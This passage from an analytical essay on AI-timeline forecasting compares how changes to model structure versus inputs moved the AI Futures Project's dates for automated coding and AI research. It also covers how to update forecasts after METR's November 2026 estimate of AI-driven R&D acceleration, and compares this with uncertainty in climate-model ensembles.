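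The size of the discrepancy is also a parameter, which makes the forecaster's distrust of the model explicit, but timeline forecasters lack a good way to estimate it. Draper describes how physicists' accepted value for the speed of light moved outside its earlier error bars every 20 years or so, because each experiment had a bias that the error bars ignored. With many experiments, statisticians could estimate how large such biases tended to be and widen the error bars. Forecasters can compare a timeline model with measured time horizons, uplift and revenue, but they can't tell from the size of an error in next year's uplift how large the error in the date of AC will be.

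Even the errors that forecasters can observe are ambiguous. Suppose coding uplift is 2 today and the model predicts that the part above 1 will double every five months, so that uplift reaches 5 in ten months. If it reaches only 3, the doubling time may be ten months, which would put AC, at an uplift of 20, another 32 months away. Or the doubling time may be right and the model may have missed a one-off setback, in which case AC is 16 months away. The measurement fits both explanations equally well, so the forecast depends on how likely the forecaster thought each was beforehand.

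## How far have AI timelines moved when the structure changed and when the inputs changed?

Between April 2025 and August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its models' equations three times and their inputs more often, and it published new dates each time. This record is a rough natural experiment on how far each kind of change moves the forecasts. It is rough because several things often changed at once and the same few people chose both the equations and the inputs. It also doesn't show whether the forecasts became more accurate.

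### Two models and three sets of inputs

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the Superhuman Coder (SC) would arrive, using a time-horizon model and a benchmarks-and-gaps model. The second model starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench and adds the time needed to close seven remaining gaps. Each author supplied a set of inputs, and professional forecasters at FutureSearch supplied a third set for the benchmarks-and-gaps model.

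| Median for SC (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All-things-considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Switching models moved Lifland's median by 16 months, from August 2027 to December 2028, but left Jurkovic's in 2027. Switching forecasters within the benchmarks-and-gaps model made a larger difference, as FutureSearch's inputs gave a median about five years later than Jurkovic's.

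Lifland and FutureSearch used the same distribution for when AI would master RE-Bench, so they disagreed mainly about the gaps. The median gaps add up to 33 months for Jurkovic, about 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch, all at the 2024 pace of progress. They disagreed most about how long AI would take to learn to work without external feedback, with medians of 3 months for Jurkovic, 6 for Lifland and 18 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents working on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and that much of the agents' success came from small adjustments guided by the score.

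This comparison probably understates how much structure matters, because the two models are closely related. Both used the same weights for the three growth curves and the same faulty formula for AI's effect on research. Their late tails also differed much more than their medians did.

Forecasters can also get the same year from very different inputs. In the time-horizon model, Lifland thought an SC needed a horizon of 10 years and Jurkovic thought 1.5 months was enough, yet both medians fell in 2027. Covering that 80-fold difference takes about 28 months of steady growth at the median doubling time, but only about 8 months on the superexponential curve. Lifland also expected an SC to multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 8.5, while Jurkovic expected 5.5, and the larger speed-up further shortened Lifland's timeline.

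### What each change was worth in May 2025

A month later, Lifland revised both models and measured the effect of each change separately, which is the closest thing to a controlled test. The table groups his changes by kind and shows how many months each added to the median.

| Change | Kind | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | Structure | +13 | +8 |
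| Superexponential growth can start later | Structure | +5 | −1 |
| Software's share of AI progress made uncertain | Input | +3 | +2 |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | Input | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of the number of researchers | Input | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of computing power | Input | 0 | +2 |
| Rate at which doublings shrink made uncertain | Input | +1 | +1 |

In the time-horizon model, the structural changes add up to 18 months and the input changes to 3. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, they add up to 7 and 6 months, respectively. The totals of 21 and 13 months differ slightly from the actual shifts of 18 and 15 months because each figure has a random error of a month or two and the changes affect one another. Making two fixed inputs uncertain moved the medians by only three or four months.

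The largest change corrected an assumption that Lifland had not noticed making. In the April version, if AI permanently doubled the research done each year, software would improve twice as fast forever. The revised version assumes that each doubling of the total research effort to date brings the same amount of progress. Suppose that total has been doubling every year. If AI then permanently doubles the research done each year, the total eventually becomes twice what it would have been. That one extra doubling adds one year's worth of progress in all, whereas the April version would have added an extra year's worth every year.

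No choice of inputs in the April version would have revealed this problem. A lower speed-up from AI could have produced similar dates, but Lifland would have had to know that the speed-up was acting too strongly.

### A critic without a rival model

In June 2025 titotal, the physicist who had objected to the 45-month ceiling, published a critique of both models. The broadest complaint was that the data could not support such elaborate equations. titotal fitted two curves to the 11 points then on METR's chart. Both curves had three adjustable numbers and grew faster than exponentially. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite time horizon and the other only a few months. titotal then drew six curves that could each be defended with a plausible story, and they put SC anywhere from less than a year away to never.

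The critique also ran the equations backwards in time. With Jurkovic's inputs, they implied that AI had slowed research in 2022 to about 0.6 times its pace without AI, whereas Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster in 2022–2024. Most of this mismatch came from the coding error in the formula for AI's speed-up. The error shifted the median by nine months, more than half the difference between Lifland's two models. Comparing the output with the past exposed the error, but mixing the two models would not have, because both contained it.

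In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters accepted the coding error and agreed that they should have checked the model against the past. They also conceded that one of their arguments for superexponential growth was flawed, that they had joined the parts of the benchmarks-and-gaps model badly, and that a widely shared graph did not come from the model. They agreed "to some extent" that their wide intervals still understated the uncertainty. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own, moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder (SC) by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

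They disagreed that superexponential growth had too much weight, and said it should have had more than 45%. They argued that a sufficiently capable AI would have an infinite time horizon, and that long tasks depend on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at those skills gets better at many long tasks at once, so later doublings should be easier.

Lifland tested this intuition by estimating how hard various jumps in time horizon would be, without first working out what his answers implied. Comparing jumps measured in hours with jumps measured in weeks implied that each doubling takes 0.93 times as much effective compute as the one before. Comparing weeks with years implied a ratio of 0.7. He kept a constant ratio for the next model, with a median of 0.92, although he knew it didn't quite match his beliefs, because 0.7 fitted the past poorly and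 he had found no better curve that was equally simple.

Fixing the bug also made the superexponential curve fit earlier time horizons well and the exponential curve fit the earliest ones worse than before. This removed some of titotal's evidence against superexponential growth, but the good fit is only weak evidence for it. The forecasters called the fit largely luck, and many curves can pass through so few points.

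Titotal's critique could not be added to a mixture of models because titotal declined to propose an alternative model, arguing that precise forecasts would only encourage overconfidence. Lifland could still correct the equations and widen the range by judgment. He defended forecasting despite these problems because people make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway. For example, someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to go to law school is implicitly assuming that it won't change the value of the degree any time soon.

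### The five-year shift of December 2025

At the end of 2025, the group replaced both models with the AI Futures Model (AIFM). With every input at Lifland's median, the old time-horizon model predicted SC in January 2027 under superexponential growth and in September 2028 under exponential growth. The AIFM predicted December 2031. The group compared it with the superexponential version, since the AIFM's median inputs also make doublings easier over time, and attributed the difference of almost five years to four changes:

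- New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend, added about one year. More than half of this came from the 80% time horizon having grown more slowly than expected.
- A smaller speed-up from automated research before SC added about two years.
- Slower projected growth in the leading company's computing power and workforce added about one year.
- Including experiment compute, the computing power that researchers need for their experiments, added about one year.

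The parameter estimates are clearly inputs, and experiment compute is clearly part of the structure. The old model treated labour as the only source of software progress, so adding AI coders always sped up research. In the AIFM, AI coders may have to wait for chips to test their ideas on, a constraint that no parameter in the old model could have represented.

The two years from automation are harder to classify. Part of the change came from correcting for diminishing returns, which is structural. The rest came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research on the way to SC. The group attributed half of that reduction to its earlier choice of an optimistic formula, which is also structural, and half to the coding error, which was neither structure nor an input.

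The projections of computing power and workforce could count as inputs or structure. A modeller would normally call them inputs, because they are numbers that the forecaster feeds into the equations. But projections can also differ in shape, and changing a single growth rate doesn't turn one in which growth continues at the same rate into one in which it slows after a few years.

If the coding error accounts for nine months here too, structure explains about two and a quarter of the five years, or three and a quarter if the projections count as structure. Structure therefore accounts for between 45% and 65% of the five years, and inputs for between 20% and 40%.

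Even those shares depend on the order in which the group made the changes. In the old model, for example, the wait is 37 months with a required horizon of 10 years and superexponential growth, and 104 months with a required horizon of 1,200 years and exponential growth. Changing the requirement first attributes 4 months of the 67-month difference to the input and 63 to the structure, while changing the curve first attributes 31 to the input and 36 to the structure. Both calculations are correct. The results differ because the requirement matters more under exponential growth.

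After the five-year shift, the date was still within the old model's 80% interval, which ended in 2039 with Lifland's inputs. But the AIFM gave only a 9% chance that SC would arrive before August 2027, the old model's median, so the old interval was a safer basis for planning than the median.

### How inputs can undo a change of structure

In Kokotajlo's December 2025 results with the AIFM, changing one input reversed most of the delay caused by a change in structure. Assuming a purely exponential time-horizon trend delayed his date for AC by five years, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time from his median of 5.5 months to about four months, the faster pace since 2024, the model gave 2030. This was not an extreme change to the input.

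Other settings of the AIFM's growth-curve parameter shift the forecast much more, which was one of METR's reasons for building a simpler model. How much a structural change moves a forecast therefore depends on how different the new structure is.

The spring of 2026 is a cleaner case because most of the changes were to the inputs. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Both used METR's revised time horizons and added newly tested AIs. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AC required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

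A few months of data and some new judgments moved both medians by about a year and a half, roughly as far as Lifland's whole May 2025 revision had. Kokotajlo's lower requirement accounts for only part of his shift. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take a little over six months at his new doubling time, or less if doublings are getting shorter.

Changing the inputs can move a forecast even further. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which inspired many of the AIFM's equations, originally put transformative AI at around 2040. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, correcting some badly mistaken estimates of its main parameters moves the median to around 2030.

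### Three anchors for automated coding

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had become dissatisfied with relying on time horizons. It wasn't clear what horizon AC required, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about the growth curve. The group therefore added the uplift and revenue anchors.

The revenue anchor uses the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer. That revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow, so their median inputs had revenue growing five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold. They then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it achieved AC.

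In their mixtures, the forecasters gave uplift the most weight because they had a clearer idea of how much uplift AC required and expected its growth to stay closer to exponential. Time horizon is easier to measure, and it tracks coding ability more directly than revenue does. Readers who commented on the post on the AI Futures Project's site were most sceptical of revenue. They pointed out that a company could sell far more AI services without getting much closer to replacing its engineers, and that pilot projects and financing deals could raise revenue without any improvement in ability.

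After adjusting the mixtures by judgment, the three forecasters published these dates for AC in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median was about seven months earlier than in the spring, and Lifland's about five. These shifts are small for such a large addition to the model, but they may be the net result of larger shifts in opposite directions, because the group also corrected the engine's estimate of present progress, which had made AC arrive too early.

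The forecasters all used the same equations, but their medians still differed by up to 26 months. As in April 2025, changing the forecaster moved the forecast date more than changing the method did.

### A mixture that added almost no spread

Kokotajlo was struck that his three anchors gave "basically the same answer". When forecasts have nearly the same centre, mixing them adds almost no between-model variance, so the mixture is about as wide as its components.

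A reader copied figures from the model's website into a comment on the AI Futures Project's post, and these allow an estimate of the effect's size. Kokotajlo's uplift anchor had 49.9% of the weight. Its 10th percentile for AC was November 2026, its median was October 2027 and its 90th percentile was May 2031. The median is 14 months from mid-August 2026. If the other two anchors each had a quarter of the weight, were equally uncertain, and had medians of 11 and 17 months from the same date, disagreement between the anchors would account for only about 2% of the variance in log time, compared with 68% in the equal mixture of Models A and B. Even with medians of 7 and 28 months, it would account for about 15%.

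Kokotajlo's final 80% interval spanned 39 months, compared with 54 for the uplift anchor alone. The difference may come partly from narrower distributions for the other anchors and partly from his decision to narrow the forecast because the methods agreed.

### Does the agreement justify more confidence?

The case for Kokotajlo's adjustment is that he chose the inputs without working out the dates they implied. Time horizons, staff surveys and company accounts are different kinds of evidence with different faults, so if one had been badly wrong, he could reasonably have expected it to give a different date from the others.

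How much confidence three estimates should add depends on how many of their errors they share. If each has an error variance of σ² and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / 3)

Averaging three estimates with independent errors makes the typical error 42% smaller than a single estimate's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is 18%, and if the correlation is 0.8, it is only 7%.

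The three methods' errors overlap, although Kokotajlo called the methods independent. All three use the AIFM's engine, and the uplift and revenue anchors both rely on the ECI. The forecasters used an ECI trend for Anthropic's models to adjust the doubling time of uplift.

The anchors also come from the same forecaster. In the spring, Kokotajlo had cut the required time horizon by two-thirds because a new AI impressed him. That is a reasonable use of evidence, but it means his general sense of how close AC was had already influenced the time-horizon anchor. The same impression could easily influence a guess about present uplift or revenue at AC. Even without looking at the results, a forecaster can choose inputs that fit a date they already find plausible.

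The agreement is surprising if the errors are independent and as large as the uplift anchor's interval suggests. Assuming the three medians fell within the 11- to 17-month range, three such estimates would land that close together only about 4% of the time, compared with about a third of the time if 90% of the error variance were shared. Agreement would also be common if the errors were independent but much smaller than the interval implies, which is closer to how Kokotajlo read the result. The agreement alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but shared error seems more likely because the methods are known to share an engine and a forecaster.

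The other forecasters' results support this. Using the same anchors and engine, Halstead got an unadjusted 70% chance of AC by January 2030, while Kokotajlo's final forecast was almost 90% by about the same date. If the agreement between the methods showed that they were accurate, they should give similar answers regardless of who supplies the inputs.

Kokotajlo also had a fourth source of evidence, which did not use the AIFM's engine. The group had compared events with the scenario *AI 2027* and estimated that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier because of this evidence and noted that it converged with the other methods. The comparison is a more independent check on the engine, but not on the forecasters, who had written the scenario and graded it partly by their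 own estimate of how much AI was speeding up research.

The agreement does make it less likely that the time-horizon anchor, previously the group's only one, was setting a requirement very different from the one that uplift or revenue would suggest. This could justify slightly more confidence in the required effective compute, but not a narrower range for the date, which also depends on how quickly the engine reaches that level. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected the harder SAR milestone in 2027, while Kokotajlo's August median for it had been around the end of 2028.

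A stronger test would be to keep Kokotajlo's estimates of present uplift and its growth but run them through someone else's equations, which treat research and computing power differently. If the date stayed the same, that would be evidence about the model's structure as well as its inputs. If the date changed, the forecaster would have a real rival model to include in the mixture.

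## What happens to each approach when new evidence contradicts the forecast?

Within three months of the August 2026 forecasts, METR estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research far more than the AIFM had predicted. A forecaster can respond by keeping the model and discarding the rollouts that don't match what happened. A forecaster with several models can also shift weight toward those that gave the event a higher probability.

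### Filtering rollouts and reweighting models

In Model A, the uplift formula, each rollout's doubling time D determines its uplift at every point until AC. Uplift starts at 2 in August 2026, and the part above 1 doubles every D months, so uplift after t months is 1 + 2^(t/D). At the median doubling time of five months, uplift should reach about 3.3 by February 2027. If engineers instead measure 5, give or take 1, that month, the forecaster keeps only the rollouts in which uplift after six months is between 4 and 6. These have doubling times between about 2.6 and 3.8 months and make up 19% of the total.

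The surviving rollouts have a median of 14 months instead of 21, and an 80% interval of 10 to 18 months instead of 12 to 37. The whole change comes from the doubling time. The distribution of required uplift stays the same because Model A draws the two inputs independently and the required level doesn't affect the path before AC.

A sharp cutoff treats an uplift of 3.99 as impossible and one of 4.01 as a perfect match. It is better to apply Bayes' rule to the sampled rollouts, keeping all of them and weighting each by how probable the measurement would be if that rollout were correct.

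The same rule applies to rival models. If Pₖ is the probability that model k gave the observation, then

new wₖ = wₖPₖ / Σ wⱼPⱼ

Suppose Models C and D start with equal weights, and C gives an event a 4% chance while D gives it 30%. If the event happens, multiplying each model's weight by the probability it gave yields 0.02 for C and 0.15 for D. Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, lowers Model C's weight to 12% and raises Model D's to 88%. A forecaster who had started with 90% on Model C would still have 55% on it.

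Filtering a pool of rollouts gives the same answer. If each model contributes 50,000 rollouts, and the event occurs in 2,000 of Model C's and 15,000 of Model D's, then 12% of the rollouts that remain come from Model C. So if a forecaster treats the choice of model as one more random input, filtering the rollouts also reweights the models.

Someone who works with the models' published distributions instead can easily update the weights on the models without updating each model's own forecast. Suppose Model C originally gave AC a 10% chance of arriving within two years and Model D gave it 40%. Changing only the weights moves the mixture from 25% to 36%. But if the observed event happened mostly in fast rollouts, the rollouts that include it might give 50% for Model C and 55% for Model D, and the correct mixture would give 54%.

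The new weights depend only on the ratio between the models' probabilities. If Model C had given the event 0.04% and Model D 0.3%, the weights would still end at 12% and 88%, although both models had predicted the event very poorly. That failure would show in the probability the whole mixture gave the event, which would be 0.17% instead of 17%.

### Sixty-four years without success

Tom Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors used both kinds of updating. According to Epoch AI, Davidson asked how likely AI was to arrive by 2036, given that it had not arrived by 2020. He considered a family of rules for learning from failed attempts, gave each rule a prior weight and updated the weights as failures accumulated.

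The two versions of the rule described earlier set the chance of success on the first attempt, p, at 1/2 and 1/100. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is m / (n + m + 1/p − 1). With one attempt a year, the chance of success within the first 16 years is 94% for p = 1/2 and 14% for p = 1/100. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next 16 years is 20% and 9%, respectively.

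Each rule updates on the failures. With equal weights on the rules, the combined chance of success by 2036 would be 14%, but the failures also reduce the weight on p = 1/2 to about 2.5%, which lowers the combined chance to 9%.

People can agree that those attempts failed but disagree about how many there were. Davidson tested different starting dates and different definitions of an attempt, such as a calendar year, a month, or a year of one researcher's work. Under every rule in the family, each failure lowers the chance that the next attempt succeeds. If AI starts to speed up research, attempts in a given year become more productive. Shifting weight between these rules can't represent that change unless the forecaster counts attempts by research effort instead of by the calendar.

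### The November surprise

METR published evidence that AI had started to speed up research on 5 November 2026, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team had worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team reviewed data on staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

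METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 until then. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

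The AI Futures Project read this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Even Kokotajlo's model-based distribution had assigned that less than a 4% chance, and mixing three anchors in August had not guarded against this result, because all three used the same underlying model.

How much a forecaster should revise the forecast depends on how reliable the 1.7 figure is. METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.3, the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt of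 Redwood Research had expected for the year.

A forecaster who is unsure of the observation should update less. Suppose a forecaster using Models C and D is only 80% sure that the event happened. If it didn't, Model C's weight should rise to 58%, because C gave that outcome 96% and D gave it 70%. Averaging the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, leaves Model C with 21%, instead of the 12% it would have if the event were certain.

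The 4% is the chance of a speed-up of *at least* 1.7. This is a good measure of how surprising the result was but a poor basis for comparing models, because a model that predicted a fivefold speed-up would have assigned "at least 1.7" a very high probability and still been badly wrong. To reweight models fairly, a forecaster should use the probability each model assigned to a narrow range around 1.7.

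### What the filtered model predicted

Lifland and colleagues left the AIFM and its parameter distributions unchanged and kept only the rollouts that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. They also made several simpler forecasts of when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AIFM, filtered for a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| AIFM, also filtered for a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |
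| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential trend in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The date from Davidson's toy model assumes a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps accelerating its own progress through better software, without more chips. Most of the other trends leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late. The last date relies on self-reports, so it could be too early if staff overestimate how much AI helps them.

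The filtered AIFM gives an earlier date than the research-taste trend because it includes further automation and because its surviving rollouts usually start from a higher level of research taste. In the median case, AI's taste in September 2026 already matched that of a median human researcher. The November figure alone does little to constrain the growth rate. Adding the May figure makes the date later because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most rollouts that match only the November figure.

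The group's forecasters expected SAR in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that the broader TED-AI milestone would arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argued that many people were making updates they should have made months earlier. Bayes' rule partly supports this argument. A forecaster who had already given a large speed-up a 30% chance has less reason to change models than one who had given it 4%, and may reach a similar forecast after a much smaller change.

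### What a filter can't find

Filtering can only select from the rollouts that the model's equations produce. When a surprising observation leaves only 4% of them, those rollouts have unusual parameter values, and the forecaster has to decide whether the world really is unusual in that way or the equations are missing something. The filtered forecast looks equally precise in both cases.

The link between faster progress and faster researchers shows how this can go wrong. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much AI would have to speed up labour to double overall progress. If better algorithms and more training compute each supplied half of the past growth in effective compute, and training compute stays on trend, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double overall progress.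 Cotra used a range of two to three times.

Algorithmic progress depends in turn on researchers' labour and on the compute they use for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so that

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on trend, a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour, because the labour needed grows with the square of the speed-up. Cotra raised this to about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and researchers then need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelvefold.

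Now suppose the pace of algorithmic progress has doubled, and a model keeps experiment compute on trend in every rollout. The filter will keep only rollouts with a labour uplift of about 4. But if the company has twice as much experiment compute as the trend implied, labour uplift is only 2. If uplift doubles every six months and SAR requires 32, the filtered model puts SAR 18 months away when it is really 24 months away. More rollouts would not help, since none of them includes the extra compute.

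A forecaster can sometimes detect a fault like this by checking the model's rollouts against several observations at once. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that quantitative measures of AI progress were moving at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. Yet by November, the 1.7-fold research speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. A good model should produce plenty of rollouts in which measured progress lags for a year or more and research then speeds up sharply. If almost none show both, the fault is more likely in the equations than in the inputs. This check still wouldn't identify which equation to change.

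Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations in both the parameters and the structure of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One obvious possible explanation is that the group had assumed a smaller research speed-up before full automation in this model.

If the group had kept its April 2025 model at a low weight instead of replacing it, the November evidence might have raised that weight. This is an advantage of keeping rival models in a mixture. But a single success doesn't show that a model's reasoning was sound. The older model's large speed-ups came partly from the coding error that the group later corrected, so reweighting would also have given more weight to a mistake.

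### Did AI cause the acceleration?

The most detailed criticism of the November update came from Tadepalli, who had at first largely accepted METR's findings. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) begins with experiment compute. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli calculated, using a model by Greenblatt, that doubling the growth of experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, without any change in how much AI helps researchers.

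On a logarithmic scale, 1.24 is 31% of a doubling, which is more than the 20% that METR's guess leaves for all causes other than AI. Tadepalli had no figures showing that Anthropic's experiment compute had grown this fast, but argued that it had probably grown faster than trend, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. If so, AI would still have caused the extra compute indirectly, but a forecaster who attributed the entire acceleration to labour uplift would overestimate how capable AI researchers already were.

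Tadepalli also doubted the self-reported uplift. The twelvefold figure came from informal polls in which staff answered with emoji, and METR itself treated them as very loose evidence. If a team's output rises with the square root of its size, making everyone seven times as fast is as useful as having 49 times as many people. Even a sevenfold uplift would then imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI.

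OpenAI had asked its researchers such a question, and the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, losing 40% of a team is equivalent to losing a speed-up of about 1.3x. Tadepalli calculated that a speed-up of this size would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, though he expected the true effect to be somewhat larger.

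The comparison is somewhat unfair to the higher figure, because the survey took place at a different company and used an older AI model, GPT-5.2, as its baseline. The 1.3 therefore excludes whatever help that model already gave. But people are less likely to answer carelessly when asked what they would give up than when asked how many times faster they feel, and the difference in baselines can't easily explain the gap between 1.3 and 12. Before the METR report, Greenblatt had said in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that finding much higher uplift than expected would substantially shorten his timelines. Better measurements of uplift would therefore improve these forecasts more than further filtering would.

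### Shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion

Tadepalli's remaining objection is that METR studied the automation of AI research, which bears on SAR but doesn't test what it takes to get from SAR to TED-AI. The AIFM assumes that this step mostly requires more AI research, while people with long timelines often think that AI will need data from other fields that is slow to collect.

The weights on the two views in a mixture should therefore not change. If a 1.7-fold speed-up had the same 4% chance under both views, multiplying each weight by 0.04 and rescaling leaves the weights as they were. The forecast date for TED-AI still moves earlier under both views because the SAR date does, but the wait between the two milestones doesn't get shorter. The filtered AIFM contains only its own version of the wait, so it can't show how much the TED-AI date depends on that wait.

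Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions in a similar way. One is that AI will soon automate AI research completely. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, which is usually called an intelligence explosion. Davidson made a strong update towards the first and a moderate one towards the second, after dividing the feedback loop into three stages:

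1. *More capable AI provides more research labour.* Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed, because labour grew quickly while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress.
2. *More labour increases total research effort.* The evidence counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. It doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace.
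3. *More research effort makes AI more capable.* Some of the acceleration seems to have come from progress being easier than expected, so Davidson raised his estimate of this effect a little.

The stages are linked. Davidson's original version of 12 November said that anyone who accepts that progress sped up, but doubts that AI supplied the extra labour, should think that each unit of research effort achieves more. Six days later he added an exception for growth in other inputs, such as hiring or experiment compute. With that exception, Tadepalli's explanation is a consistent alternative, since it requires no change to any of the three stages.

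Judging the two conclusions separately can change the forecast considerably. A forecaster might give full automation of AI research by 2028 a 20% chance, and an intelligence explosion a 40% chance if that happens, which makes the chance of both 8%. If new evidence raises the chance of automation to 60% but doesn't change the second estimate, the chance of both rises to 24%. If the evidence also raises the second estimate to 50%, the chance of both rises to 30%. Most of that increase comes from the higher chance of automation by 2028, which a critic who rejects the feedback loop entirely can still accept.

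## Which kind of uncertainty is larger in fields that have measured both?

Climate scientists, economists and energy modellers have compared how much a forecast changes when they vary a model's inputs and when they vary the model itself. The inputs have usually accounted for more of the spread. But this can reverse when researchers forecast a different quantity or vary different inputs, so a timeline forecaster can't simply adopt a figure from any of these fields.

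### One climate model with many settings

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Researchers have estimated its uncertainty in both ways. Global climate models are too coarse to simulate individual clouds, so modellers use simplified formulas for small-scale processes, often without knowing the right parameter values. *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* (Tebaldi and Knutti, 2007) distinguishes perturbed physics ensembles, which run one model with different parameter values, from multi-model ensembles, which run models with different structures.

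In 2004, a team led from the UK's Met Office changed 29 parameters of one climate model, one at a time, to make 53 versions. The team then estimated the results of four million combinations of settings by assuming that the effects of single changes add up. The resulting estimates of climate sensitivity had a 5–95% range of 1.9 to 5.3 °C, or 2.4 to 5.4 °C after the team gave more weight to versions that reproduced the present climate well. Sensitivities in fifteen models from different research centres ranged from 2.0 to 5.1 °C, so varying one model's parameters produced about as much spread as using different models.

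A year later, *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels of greenhouse gases* (Stainforth, Aina and colleagues, 2005) reported a much wider range from the same atmospheric model. The researchers changed six parameters for clouds and rain, often several at once, and analysed 2,578 runs from volunteers' home computers. Sensitivity ranged from 1.9 to 11.5 °C, more than twice the range across the leading models of the time. Most versions had sensitivities close to the unmodified model's 3.4 °C, but 4.2% were above 8 °C.

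The upper tail is long because climate sensitivity is inversely proportional to a feedback parameter, the extra heat the planet loses for each degree of warming. Halving that parameter doubles the sensitivity, while raising it by half reduces the sensitivity by only a third. Stainforth and colleagues also found that adding up the effects of single changes systematically underestimated the sensitivity of model versions with several changes, so the 2004 team's shortcut may have missed part of the tail.

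This doesn't show that parameters matter more than structure, because a range gets wider as more versions are added. Stainforth and colleagues had about 400 distinct versions. If both ensembles were random draws from the same bell curve, one with 400 members would have a range about 1.7 times as wide as one with 15. The upper tail also depended on one parameter, which controls how much rising air in storm clouds mixes with the air around it. Without the versions that changed this parameter, no sensitivity exceeded 8 °C. The team called its choice of parameters and values relatively arbitrary, and declined to turn the results into a probability distribution.

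Observations didn't rule out any of the versions either, because all of them, including those with extreme sensitivities, reproduced the present climate about as well as other leading models did.

### Why climate models are not independent draws

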